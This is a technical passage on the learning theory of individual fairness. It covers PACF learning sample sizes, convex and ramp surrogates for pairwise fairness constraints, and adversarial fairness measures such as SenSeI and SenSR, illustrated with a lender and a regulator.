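Rothblum and Yona pass over this step in their proof of the general result, Theorem 4.1. They bound the error of ĥ by the lowest *empirical* error among predictors that look fair *on the sample*, and stop there, although their definition refers to true error and true fairness. The missing step appears later in the same paper, as Claim 5.5. Write H^{α,γ} for the predictors in H that are (α,γ)-fair in the population and Ĥ^{α,γ} for those that are (α,γ)-fair on the sample. With high probability,

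$$H^{\alpha-\Delta,\,\gamma-1/G}\ \subseteq\ \widehat H^{\alpha,\gamma}\ \subseteq\ H^{\alpha+\Delta,\,\gamma+1/G}.$$

The right inclusion gives fairness, and the left inclusion ensures that the benchmark passes. Rothblum and Yona state the claim for linear predictors, but it follows directly from the two-sided convergence theorem, so it holds for any class the theorem covers.

Theorem 4.1 allots all of ε_α and ε_γ to the fairness of the output. The repair reserves half of each tolerance for the benchmark, which multiplies the required sample size by about 16.

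The lender can avoid most of this increase. The population determines h° before anyone draws a sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor is enough to show that h° passes, with no extra slack in γ. Only the fairness of the output needs uniform convergence. For the linear predictors of the previous section, with ε_α = ε_γ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the sharper constants, treating h° as a single fixed predictor reduces the required sample from about 1.4 million people, when both tolerances are split, to about 105,000.

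### What happens without a margin

Whether the benchmark meets the constraints on the sample is easy to overlook. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) studied learning under general constraints on averages. They stated that constrained empirical risk minimisation learns any PAC-learnable class at the ordinary rate, using the same limits on the sample as in the population.

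A later example in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) contradicts this. It has two candidates and two constraints. The better candidate has a loss of 1/16 and satisfies both constraints exactly at their limits. On the sample, however, it fails one constraint if the average of some random numbers centred on zero is positive, and the other if that average is negative. The average is exactly zero with probability zero, so the learner always returns the worse candidate, with a loss of 1/8, however much data it has.

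Chamon and colleagues consider loosening the constraints on the sample so that the better candidate passes. They point out that the looser test may also admit candidates that the original constraints exclude, and that it is hard to know how much to loosen it. PACF learning avoids this problem because its benchmark must be fair by a margin.

### Two sample sizes for one theorem

Rothblum and Yona give two different sample sizes for this result. In the introduction, as Theorem 1.4, they state

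$$m=O\left(\frac{r^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\min\{\varepsilon,\varepsilon_\alpha,\varepsilon_\gamma\}^2}\right)$$

for classes with Rademacher complexity r/√m. In Theorem 4.1, the sample size is the larger of two numbers. One is the ordinary requirement for accuracy, and the other grows like 1/(ε_α ε_γ)². The abstract of the version that Rothblum and Yona published at the ICML conference in 2018 gives no rate.

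The proof supports only the larger sample size. The introduction presents Theorem 1.4 as a consequence of the fairness theorem, but the fairness theorem's sample size already contains the product of the two tolerances.

The difference is large in practice. If all the tolerances are 0.1, the factor is 100 under Theorem 1.4 and 10,000 under Theorem 4.1. With ε_α = 0.005, ε_γ = 0.05 and a larger ε, the factors are 40,000 and 16 million.

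*Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention* repeats the smaller rate. It gives the product for uniform convergence, then claims that an exponential-time learner, which evaluates every hypothesis, needs fewer records. But that learner relies on the same uniform convergence, so extra computing time can't make up for the missing records. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's main use of the formula, which is to rank groups by how much data they need, because both rates are proportional to r². In census data on income, black men ranked as needing the most data of four groups by race and gender, but the dataset had only 2,616 of them, compared with 19,174 white men.

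The smaller rate is correct for finite classes, where the bound does not depend on ε_γ. But for linear predictors with an unlimited number of features, uniform convergence needs the product, as the previous section showed.

### Fairness without repayment records

Since the fairness test doesn't need repayment outcomes, the accuracy and fairness halves of the proof can use different data. For the same linear predictors, ε = 0.1 takes about 1,600 applicants with known outcomes, and the lender's 5,000 records bring ε down to about 0.06. Fairness requires 105,000 forms, but the lender could collect most of them from people whose loans are still running.

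Hopkins and colleagues use the same separation to show that a learner for the realisable case, where a fair predictor in H makes no errors, can be turned into an agnostic one. Their method takes a set of people whose outcomes are unknown and lists every way the predictors in H could label them. It runs the realisable learner once on each labelling, producing a finite list of candidates. With high probability, one of these is both fair and close to the benchmark. The method then chooses the fair candidate with the lowest error on a separate set of people whose outcomes are known. In practice, the learner would also need to test the candidates for fairness, which requires more application forms but no more outcomes. The result concerns how much data is needed, not computing time, because the number of labellings can be enormous.

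### Strong and relaxed guarantees

The definition above is *strong* PACF learning. As the sample grows, the lender can shrink ε_α and ε_γ towards zero, and the benchmark approaches the best predictor the regulator allows. *Relaxed* PACF learning keeps the fairness condition but replaces the benchmark's limits with stricter ones, α' ≤ α and γ' ≤ γ, which need not approach the regulator's limits even as the sample grows.

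A regulator gets the same protection from both. With probability at least 1 − δ, the lender's rule is (α,γ)-approximately fair towards the population. The regulator can check this afterwards, because testing one finished rule takes far fewer people than learning it. But it should not expect the lender to do much better than the limit, because minimising error favours the steep rule, with violations on 4% of pairs, over the gentle one, with 0.2%. A regulator that does not want a violation rate near 5% should set a lower α.

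The choice matters more to the lender. Under a strong guarantee with ε_α = 1%, its error is at most 8% + ε. Under a relaxed guarantee with α' = 1%, the benchmark is the gentle rule, and the lender can be sure only that its error is at most 12% + ε, even with unlimited data. It may do better by luck, but it can't directly measure how far it falls short of the best permitted rule, because it doesn't know that rule's accuracy. As long as the tolerances do not exceed α' and γ', the relaxed benchmark still includes every perfectly fair predictor in H, so the lender does at least about as well as the best of those. Rothblum and Yona's polynomial-time algorithms provide only the relaxed guarantee.

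## Can a fair and accurate predictor be found in reasonable time?

Constrained empirical risk minimisation, taken literally, means testing every predictor in H. For linear predictors with 20 features, even the finite set of rounded weight vectors from the sample-size calculation has 41²⁰ members, about 2 × 10³². A usable algorithm must find a good predictor without testing them all. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

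Convex optimisation is the standard way to find such a predictor in reasonable time. A set of weight vectors is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of two points never exceeds the same weighted average of its values at those points. When a convex function is minimised over a convex set, any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall, and standard solvers find it in polynomial time. The error of a linear predictor is convex in its weights, but the weight vectors that satisfy the limit on the violation rate do not form a convex set.

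### Counting violations

Suppose the lender uses two features, income and savings, each scaled from −1 to 1, and has two matched pairs of applicants. One pair differs only in income, with features (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the other only in savings, with features (0, 1) and (0, −1). The metric permits a difference of 0.2 within each pair, and γ = 0.1. The table compares three linear predictors h(x) = (1 + ⟨w,x⟩)/2.

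| Weights w | Difference, income pair | Difference, savings pair | Pairs in violation | Average excess over 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.3 |

With α = 50%, the first two predictors pass and their average fails, so the set of predictors that pass is not convex.

The hard part is choosing which pairs to treat unfairly. Once the lender has chosen them, it can drop them, and the remaining constraints are convex. But with 2,500 pairs and α = 1%, it may violate 25 of them, and there are about 5 × 10⁵⁹ ways to pick 25. The half-space count from the section on sample sizes shows that linear predictors can produce far fewer patterns of violations, at most (2eN/k)^k for N pairs and k features. Searching these patterns takes polynomial time if k is fixed, but for ten features the bound is still about 2 ×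 10³¹. Rothblum and Yona say they know of no efficient way to solve the problem, but they do not prove that it is hard in general.

### Adding up the excess

They replace the number of violations with their average size. The ℓ1 fairness loss of h is

$$\xi(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'\sim D}\big[\max\{0,\ |h(x)-h(x')|-d(x,x')\}\big],$$

and its empirical version, ξ̂(h), is the average of the same quantity over the N matched pairs. For a linear predictor, the difference in treatment is |⟨w, x − x'⟩|/2, which is convex in w. Subtracting the known distance, replacing negative values by zero and averaging over pairs all preserve convexity. The predictors with ξ̂(h) ≤ τ therefore form a convex set for any limit τ. In the last column of the table, the averaged predictor has a lower loss than either of the other two.

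A regulator who has set α and γ still needs a limit on violations. Rothblum and Yona's Lemma 2.10 relates the two measures. For any γ and γ' between 0 and 1,

$$\widehat V_{\gamma'}(h)\le\tau-\gamma'\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \widehat\xi(h)\le\tau\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \widehat V_{\gamma}(h)\le\frac{\tau}{\gamma}.$$

For the second implication, let v be the share of pairs whose excess is above γ. These pairs alone contribute at least vγ to the average, so vγ ≤ τ. The argument needs γ > 0, because the average can be small even if every pair has a tiny violation.

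For the first, let v' be the share of pairs whose excess is above γ'. The excess is at most 1 on those pairs and at most γ' on the rest, so

$$\widehat\xi(h)\ \le\ v'\cdot1+(1-v')\,\gamma'\ \le\ v'+\gamma'\ \le\ \tau.$$

The lemma's bound on the violation rate can be loose. In the earlier example with five applicants, three pairs exceed their permitted differences by 0.35, 0.40 and 0.05, and the ℓ1 loss is 0.064. At γ = 0.1, the lemma gives an upper bound of 64% on the violation rate, while the true rate is 16%.

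Rothblum and Yona switch between sums and averages in this part of their paper, but an implementation should use averages. With a sum, τ = 0.01 would limit the total excess across all 2,500 pairs to 0.01, which would require almost perfect fairness on the sample.

### The convex program

The lender can now solve

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{w,\,\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N}\quad &\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\left|\frac{1+\langle w,x_i\rangle}{2}-y_i\right|\\ \text{subject to}\quad &\tfrac12\,|\langle w,\,x_j-x_j'\rangle|\ \le\ d(x_j,x_j')+\xi_j\quad\text{for each matched pair } j,\\ &\xi_j\ge0,\qquad \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\xi_j\le\tau,\qquad \|w\|\le1.\end{aligned}$$

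The variable ξⱼ is the excess the lender allows on pair j. (The published program leaves out the factor of ½ in the fairness constraint, which makes the constraint stricter than the definition.) Since every prediction lies between 0 and 1 and every outcome is 0 or 1, the absolute values in the objective can be removed. An applicant who repaid contributes 1 − h(x), and one who defaulted contributes h(x). The result is a linear program with one additional constraint on the length of w. With 20 features and 5,000 records, it has 2,520 unknowns, a modest size for a standard solver.

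The lender can meet the regulator's limits in the sample by setting τ = αγ. To meet them in the population, it has to set τ slightly lower to allow for sampling error. Rothblum and Yona prove that this gives a relaxed PACF learner. Its output is (α,γ)-approximately fair in the population, and for every γ', its error approaches or beats that of the best (αγ − γ', γ')-fair linear predictor.

They obtain the population guarantee from their theorem on violation rates, which is expensive. For α = γ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and tolerances ε_α = ε_γ = 0.005, their formula gives about 260 trillion people. But the ℓ1 loss has no jump, so it does not need the ramp that drives up that number. The functions in the ℓ1 loss have slope at most 1, and the Rademacher bound applies directly. For linear predictors, with 95% confidence,

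$$|\xi(h)-\widehat\xi(h)|\ \le\ \frac{2+1.36}{\sqrt N}\quad\text{for every } h.$$

With τ = 0.005 on the sample and about 452,000 pairs, which take roughly 900,000 people, the true loss is at most 0.01 and the true violation rate at γ = 0.1 is at most 10%. Every perfectly fair linear predictor still passes the sample test, because it has no excess on any pair.

### What the relaxation costs

With α = γ = 0.1, the regulator lets the lender exceed the permitted difference by more than 0.1 on up to 10% of pairs. The program's limit is τ = 0.01. If we take γ' = 0.005, then α' = 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005, so the lender competes only with predictors that exceed the permitted difference by more than 0.005 on at most 0.5% of pairs. Both α' and γ' are a twentieth of what the regulator permits. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, dividing τ evenly gives α' = γ' = 0.00025.

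These figures are slightly too pessimistic, because the accuracy guarantee also compares the output with every other predictor whose ℓ1 loss is at most τ. For example, a predictor that exceeds its limit by exactly 0.05 on 20% of pairs has an ℓ1 loss of 0.01. It meets the program's constraint but fails the lemma's first condition for every γ'.

But the program does lose accuracy. In the earlier example, everybody has a credit score of 700, and one field on the form, which the metric ignores, predicts exactly who will repay. With γ = 0.1, the lender may give applicants who will repay a probability of 0.55 and the others 0.45, for an error of 45%. Half of all pairs contain one applicant of each kind, so this rule has an ℓ1 loss of 0.05, five times the limit. The program has to narrow the gap to 0.02, which raises the error to 49%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

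A small change to the program recovers much of this. The convexity argument still holds if the lender chooses a starting slack γ₀ below γ and averages max{0, |h(x) − h(x')| − d(x,x') − γ₀} instead. A pair that exceeds its distance by more than γ now contributes at least γ − γ₀, so the limit becomes τ = α(γ − γ₀). Any predictor that is (τ, γ₀)-fair on the sample meets this limit, since no pair contributes more than 1. With γ₀ = 0.05, the benchmark may exceed the permitted difference by 0.05 on every pair, and by more on 0.5% of pairs. In the population where everyone scores 700, the error falls to 47%, and with γ₀ = 0.09 it falls to 45.4%. The lender needs more data as γ₀ approaches γ, because τ shrinks and the sampling error has to shrink with it.

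No choice of γ₀ brings α' close to α, because a single violation can be as large as 1, and a convex penalty that reaches 1 at an excess of γ must keep rising beyond γ. One large violation therefore uses up as much of the allowance as many small ones.

### Steeper predictors

Linear predictors also have limited accuracy, because their output must stay between 0 and 1 across the whole unit ball, so their slope is at most ½. If good and bad borrowers lie on opposite sides of a boundary through the centre, each 0.2 away from it, the best linear predictor gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and its error is 40%.

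Logistic predictors can change faster. They have the form h(x) = φ_ℓ(⟨w,x⟩), where

$$\phi_\ell(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4\ell z}}$$

is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, with a maximum slope of ℓ. The class contains all such predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and ℓ ≤ L. With L = 3, the two kinds of borrower get about 0.92 and 0.08, and the error is 8%, provided the metric permits such a difference. In general, the class is accurate when most people are further than 1/L from the boundary.

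The sigmoid breaks convexity even if the lender adds up the excess. Suppose two applicants have a single feature, with values 1 and 0.5, and their scores may differ by at most 0.05. With ℓ = 3 and a weight of 0, both score 0.5. With a weight of 1, both are near the flat top of the curve and score 1.000 and 0.998. Both weights are fair, but a weight of 0.3, between them, is unfair because it gives scores of 0.973 and 0.858, which differ by 0.115.

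Ordinary logistic regression avoids a similar problem by replacing the prediction error with a convex loss. But the fairness constraint compares the predicted probabilities directly, and Rothblum and Yona see no obvious convex substitute for the sigmoid in that constraint. They instead use a construction from *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan, 2010).

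The idea is to approximate the sigmoid by a polynomial, and then to treat products of features as new features. With two features, for instance,

⟨w,x⟩² = w₁²x₁² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂ + w₂²x₂².

This is quadratic in x but linear in the new features x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². Write ψ(x) for the infinitely long list of all such products, scaled so that

$$\langle\psi(x),\psi(x')\rangle=\sum_{j=0}^\infty 2^{-j}\langle x,x'\rangle^j=\frac{1}{1-\frac12\langle x,x'\rangle}.$$

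Any polynomial in ⟨w,x⟩ can then be written as ⟨v,ψ(x)⟩, which is linear in v. The difference between two people's predictions is also linear in v, so the fairness constraint is convex in v, as it was for linear predictors. The best v is a weighted sum of the vectors ψ(xᵢ) for the people in the sample, so the program has one weight per person. It uses only the formula on the right, which is called a kernel, so the lender never has to write out ψ(x).

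The program searches all vectors v with ‖v‖² ≤ B, most of which do not correspond to any logistic predictor. This is improper learning, in which the learner may return a predictor outside H and uses H only as the benchmark for accuracy. The predictor's output may fall outside [0, 1], but the lender can clip it to that range, since clipping never increases an error or the difference between two people's predictions. For a regulator, the main drawback is that the lender can no longer explain its rule with one weight per feature.

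### How large "polynomial" can be

For every constant L, Rothblum and Yona prove the same relaxed guarantee for logistic predictors as for linear ones, with a sample size and running time polynomial in the inverse tolerances. To make sure that the larger class contains a close approximation to every logistic predictor, they set

$$B=6L^4+\exp\big(9L\ln(4L/\varepsilon)+5\big).$$

With L = 3 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 27 × ln 120 + 5, or about 134, and B is about 2 × 10⁵⁸. The required number of records is larger than B, and so exceeds the number of atoms in the Earth, which is about 10⁵⁰. For fixed L, B is polynomial in 1/ε, but its degree is 9L, so with L = 3, halving ε multiplies B by 2²⁷, or about 134 million.

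Most of that number comes from the proof rather than the problem. The polynomial

p(z) = 0.5 + 2.35z − 9.56z³ + 21.37z⁵ − 21.79z⁷ + 8.14z⁹

stays within 0.05 of the sigmoid with slope 3 for all z between −1 and 1, which is the accuracy that the proof needs for ε = 0.1. If βⱼ is the coefficient of zʲ, the corresponding ‖v‖² is at most the sum of βⱼ²2ʲ, which is about 110,000 here. Flatter sigmoids need less, because the lender can stretch the same polynomial. So B = 110,000 is enough.

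Even then, convexity greatly increases the number of records needed. The larger class has a Rademacher complexity of up to √(2B/m), and bringing that bound down to 0.05 takes 88 million records. The logistic predictors themselves have a complexity of at most 3/√m, so 3,600 records would be enough if the lender could search them directly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the worst-case B to be pessimistic in many cases, and suggest choosing B by cross-validation, which means trying several values and comparing the results on held-out data. Rothblum and Yona's fairness guarantee holds for any fixed B, given enough records for that B, so a lender that compares ten values can keep the guarantee by dividing δ by ten. A smaller B weakens only the comparison with logistic predictors.

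The exponential growth with L is harder to avoid. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that no algorithm, even an improper learner, can learn these predictors in time polynomial in L, assuming that a certain problem of finding short vectors in lattices has no polynomial-time solution. Rothblum and Yona take this as a sign that their kernel method cannot achieve polynomial dependence on L, but the result applies to every PACF learner. Such a learner must work for all metrics, including the one that puts any two people at distance 1. Fairness then imposes no constraint, so the learner must solve the ordinary learning problem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved hard.

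### Penalties that follow the count more closely

Kim, Ohn and colleagues instead accept a non-convex problem so that the limit on their penalty matches the original limit on violations as the sample grows.

Many fair-learning methods replace the count with a hinge, the penalty that support vector machines use for prediction errors. If u is the difference in treatment minus the permitted difference, the hinge is max{0, 1 + u − γ}. The next table shows the penalties for a pair with a permitted difference of 0.2 and γ = 0.1.

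| Difference in treatment | Count | ℓ1 loss | Hinge | Ramp of width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1 |

The hinge penalty is 0.7 for equal treatment and rises with any difference in treatment, permitted or not. For any pair with d(x,x') ≤ 1 − γ, it equals |h(x) − h(x')| plus a constant, so training with it pushes all these pairs towards equal treatment, whatever differences the metric permits. If credit scores are spread evenly between 300 and 850 and γ = 0.05, even approving everyone has an average hinge penalty of 0.29 under the regulator's metric, so no predictor would meet a limit of 0.01. The ℓ1 loss divided by γ is also a hinge, but it starts to rise only when a difference exceeds what the metric permits.

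Raising the hinge limit does not make the hinge constraint match the original one. Kim, Ohn and colleagues tested this on simulated data with two features, using Rothblum and Yona's definition with γ = 0.3. They evaluated linear models on a 200 × 200 grid of weight vectors. For each α, they found which models satisfied the original constraint, then looked for the hinge limit whose set of passing models was most similar. As α increased, even the closest match got worse. The mismatch stayed small at every α when they used the ramp from the proof of uniform convergence, with widths of 0.01 and 0.1.

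The ramp works because the true violation rate exceeds the ramp's average by at most Mb, where b is the ramp's width and M is the predictor-dependent constant from the section on sample sizes. This gap vanishes as b shrinks. Kim, Ohn and colleagues prove rates for a group standard and for uniform individual fairness, a variant that compares each person with the worst-treated person nearby. The amount by which the trained model exceeds the limit α is at most of order

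Mb + (Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses) + √(ln n / n),

plus whatever margin they add to α during training, where n is the number of records. They can keep b as large as order √(ln n / n) without slowing convergence, which helps because a wider ramp is closer to convex and so easier to train with.

For deep neural networks they also bound the loss of accuracy. The benchmark is the best of *all* functions that meet the limit α, with no stricter α' as in the convex program. If that function has smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) and people have k features, both the excess loss and the excess unfairness shrink about as fast as

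$$n^{-s/(2s+k)}(\ln n)^{3/2},$$

as long as M stays bounded. With s = 2 and k = 10, the first factor is n^(−1/7), so reaching 0.1 takes ten million records even without the logarithm.

### Experiments with the ramp

Kim, Ohn and colleagues compared the ramp with the hinge on three public datasets, Adult (income), Bank and Law, where the sensitive attributes were gender, age and race respectively. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units on 60% of each dataset, used 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and repeated the random split three times. They tuned both methods to about the same accuracy and then measured consistency, the share of people whose predicted class stays the same when only the sensitive attribute changes.

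| Dataset | Accuracy, hinge | Accuracy, ramp | Consistency, hinge | Consistency, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.60% | 84.36% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| Bank | 90.29% | 90.14% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Law | 83.75% | 83.99% | 98.5% | 98.6% |

The standard errors are between 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points, so these differences could easily be noise. A second test on Adult showed a clearer advantage for the ramp. Changing the entry for a spouse flipped 6.4% of predictions with the hinge and 3.0% with the ramp. Changing gender and race flipped 3.3% with the hinge and 1.5% with the ramp. With SenSeI, an earlier method that limits the average worst-case difference, the spouse change flipped 5.5% and the gender and race change flipped 3.7%. Its similarity to the hinge is expected, because with γ = 0.01 the hinge is that difference plus 0.99.

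None of this measures fairness under a metric like the regulator's. Consistency compares the yes-or-no predictions, not the probabilities, for real people and for copies of them that differ in one or two fields.

### What non-convex training leaves unproved

The convergence theorems describe the exact minimiser of a non-convex problem. In their experiments, Kim, Ohn and colleagues used gradient descent, which may stop at a local minimum. They therefore trained from several random starting points and kept the fairest model. Starting from the hinge solution gave similar results. They also tried the convex-concave procedure, which writes the ramp as one convex function minus another. At each step, it replaces the second function with a straight-line approximation at the current solution and solves the resulting convex problem. The procedure always reaches a local minimum, but nobody has shown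 how far that minimum is from the global one.

A predictor at a poor local minimum can still be fair. Uniform convergence covers every predictor in H, however it was found, so the lender can count the final model's violations and apply the usual bound. But the lender cannot verify that no other fair predictor would have been much more accurate. For linear predictors, the lender can combine the two approaches by solving the convex program first, using its solution as the starting point for the convex-concave procedure, and accepting the new predictor only if it has a lower empirical error and passes the test on violations. The result keeps the convex program's relaxed guarantee and may do better, although certifying it takes the larger samples that violation rates require.

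More recent work has not closed the gap for general metrics. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, still describes enforcing pairwise constraints directly as generally intractable and reports that most methods train with relaxed substitutes. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed algorithms that train networks under explicit constraints. Only three handled inequality constraints estimated from random samples, and none had a convergence guarantee general enough for ordinary deep networks, whose losses are neither convex nor smooth. Their benchmark limits differences in loss between groups, and limiting differences between pairs of individuals would raise the same difficulty with far more terms to sample.

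The theory of substitute penalties has advanced mainly for group fairness. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) replaces the step function with a smooth non-convex curve. It imposes the limit on unfairness as a hard constraint, because adding a penalty term to the objective does not ensure that the trained model meets the limit. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a substitute to lead to the right classifier as its risk approaches the minimum. Suitable versions of the logistic, hinge and exponential losses satisfy this condition for two standards of group fairness. The hinge can therefore be a valid substitute in some settings, but a comparable condition for pairs under a metric would need its own proof.

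*Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) gives a training method that guarantees individual fairness for every possible input to a neural network. The method starts from a provably fair network and uses only training updates that preserve fairness. Its definition of fairness requires identical predictions for people who differ only in sensitive attributes such as race or gender, which corresponds to a metric with distance 0 for those pairs and 1 for all others. A network that never receives the sensitive attributes meets this definition automatically, but it can still treat applicants with credit scores of 700 and 699 in opposite ways, which the regulator's metric forbids.

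Perfect fairness is a convex requirement if the lender optimises over functions directly instead of over the weights of a model. *The First-Order Oracle Complexity of Lipschitz Convex Optimization in Nondual Settings* (2026) uses individual fairness as an example of optimisation over the set of all Lipschitz functions. Dwork and colleagues' linear program is also convex because its unknowns are the predictions. But when the lender optimises over all fair functions, the number of records needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the metric.

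## What if each person is compared with the worst-treated similar person?

Two random applicants are often too different for the metric to restrict how the lender treats them, so a low violation rate may only mean that few of the sampled pairs were similar enough to test the model. The lender can avoid this by searching for the second person instead of drawing them at random. For each applicant in its records, it looks for the similar person whom the model treats most differently. This person can be hypothetical, because the lender knows the metric for every possible application form. It can invent a form, measure its distance from the applicant's and run the model on it.

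The model that refuses everyone from one small town gives other applicants with a score of 700 an approval probability of 0.8. Random pairs seldom include anyone from that town, and the lender's records may contain nobody from it. But the lender can take the form of any other applicant with a score of 700, change the town to that one, and see the probability fall from 0.8 to 0. The metric ignores towns, so the distance between the two forms is zero, and the lender can detect the violation using any such applicant.

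Social scientists have long tested employers this way in correspondence studies. *SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) cites one in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. When a model replaces the employer, a computer can search for the most revealing change automatically.

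### Three ways to score the search

Kim, Ohn and colleagues count people. Their uniform individual fairness requires

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}|h(x)-h(x')|>\gamma\Big]\le\alpha.$$

Here ε is a search radius. At most a fraction α of people may have someone within distance ε whose probability differs from theirs by more than γ. The metric is used only to determine who is comparable, so γ limits the whole difference in probability rather than the excess over d(x,x').

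Yurochkin and Sun average the differences instead. Their method, SenSeI (short for sensitive set invariance), pairs each person x with a person x' chosen by an adversary, and measures

$$R(h)=\max\ \mathbb{E}\,|h(x)-h(x')|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon,$$

where x follows the population and x' can be anyone. The budget ε applies to the average distance, so the adversary can save on some people and go further for others. Kim, Ohn and colleagues describe SenSeI as if every person had a separate radius of ε, which gives a smaller value.

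The earliest of the three measures uses the model's loss. In *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) ask how much worse the model performs if an adversary moves people to comparable positions while their outcomes stay the same. They call the property distributionally robust fairness and the training method SenSR. The adversary must keep the fair Wasserstein distance between the original and altered populations within a set limit. This distance is the smallest total penalty for turning one population into the other, where moving a person from x to x' adds a penalty of d(x,x')² and changing an outcome adds an infinite one. Under the regulator's metric, moving everybody to another town adds no penalty.

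Yurochkin and colleagues' formal definition limits the loss after the move, but their theorems mostly concern how much the move increases the loss.

*Black Loans Matter* (Weber, Botros and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a lender that uses postcodes as a proxy for race. The lender accepts 80% of Black applicants from wealthy Black neighbourhoods and 20% of those from elsewhere, but 60% and 40% of white applicants with the same finances. If the two types of applicant are equally common within each race, both races have an average acceptance rate of 50%, so the lender passes a check on group averages. Under a metric that compares household income and ignores postcodes, the adversary can move high-income applicants into low-income postcodes, which raises the loss sharply.

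The earlier example with five applicants shows how the three measures differ. Suppose the five forms are the only possible ones, and that A to D repaid while E defaulted. Let ε = 0.1 for the first two measures and 0.1² = 0.01 for SenSR, whose budget is in squared distance. The loss is |h(x) − y|.

| Applicant | Approval probability | Largest difference within 0.1 | Difference under SenSeI | Added loss under SenSR |
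|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 |
| D | 0.55 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| E | 0.20 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Result | | 60% exceed γ = 0.1 | Average 0.33 | Average 0.20 |

The random-pair violation rate for the same predictor was 16%. SenSeI's adversary uses the last of its budget to move two sevenths of E's weight to B's position. B and E differ by 0.60 and the metric permits 0.70, so SenSeI also counts permitted differences. A perfectly fair predictor can have an R(h) of up to ε. SenSR's adversary leaves C in place, because C repaid and every move within the budget would lower C's loss. C has the clearest grievance but adds nothing to the score, and the unfairness is captured through A, B and D, who would do worse in C's position.

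### Putting a price on distance

Searching over every possible altered population looks hopeless, but a duality theorem reduces it to a separate search for each person. For SenSeI,

$$R(h)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'}\big(|h(x)-h(x')|-\lambda\,d(x,x')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The number λ is a penalty per unit of distance. For a given λ, the adversary chooses x' separately for each person to maximise the loss minus the penalty. In the example, the best λ is 6/7. The budget term is then 0.086 and the average loss minus the penalty is 0.249, which add up to 0.33 again.

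Half of the theorem is easy to prove. A plan within the budget has an average distance of at most ε. Since profit is the difference minus λ times the distance, the plan's average difference is at most λε plus its average profit. No plan can beat the best profit for each person, so every λ ≥ 0 gives a valid upper bound on R(h), and the lender does not have to find the best λ.

Setting λ = 1 connects this measure to the ℓ1 fairness loss. The inner maximum becomes the largest amount by which any comparison involving x exceeds its permitted difference. In the example, this largest excess averages 0.24, while the ℓ1 loss, which averages over random pairs, is 0.064.

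SenSR has the same dual form, with the loss at x' in place of the difference in treatment and d² in place of d. Both training algorithms repeat three steps on small batches of records. First, they search for the x' that maximises each person's loss or difference in treatment, minus a penalty for the distance moved. They then raise the penalty rate if the average move exceeds the limit, or lower it if the average is below the limit. Finally, they adjust the model's weights to do better at the x' they found.

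### SenSR's guarantee

Let δₙ be the largest difference, over all models in H, between the worst-case loss in the population and the worst-case loss on a sample of n people. If the lender knows the metric exactly, Yurochkin and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 gives, with probability at least 1 − t,

$$\delta_n\ \le\ \frac{48\,\mathfrak C}{\sqrt n}+\frac{48\,L\,D^2}{\sqrt{n\varepsilon}}+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/t)}{2n}}.$$

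The full proposition has a further term for errors in the metric, which vanishes here.

The last term is the usual error from estimating an average from a sample, where $M$ is the largest possible loss. The first term contains the entropy integral $\mathfrak C$ of the class of losses. It measures how many functions it takes to approximate every loss in the class, at every level of precision and everywhere in the domain. The bound covers the whole domain because an adversary may move the sampled people anywhere, while Rademacher complexity depends only on the losses at the original sample.

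The middle term is needed because the best value of the dual variable depends on the sample. D is the largest distance between two people, which is 1 in the lender example. For two people with the same outcome, the losses may differ by at most L·d(x,x'). Under that condition, the best value of the dual variable never exceeds L/√ε, so the proof has to cover only a limited range of values.

Yurochkin and colleagues point out that L may be much larger than the constant in the definition of metric fairness, so most models that meet the condition are still unfair. But the condition excludes some of the worst cases. If two people are at distance zero, their losses must be equal for any finite L. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the model that refuses one town, or a network that uses gender as a feature when the metric ignores gender, as in one of Yurochkin and colleagues' experiments.

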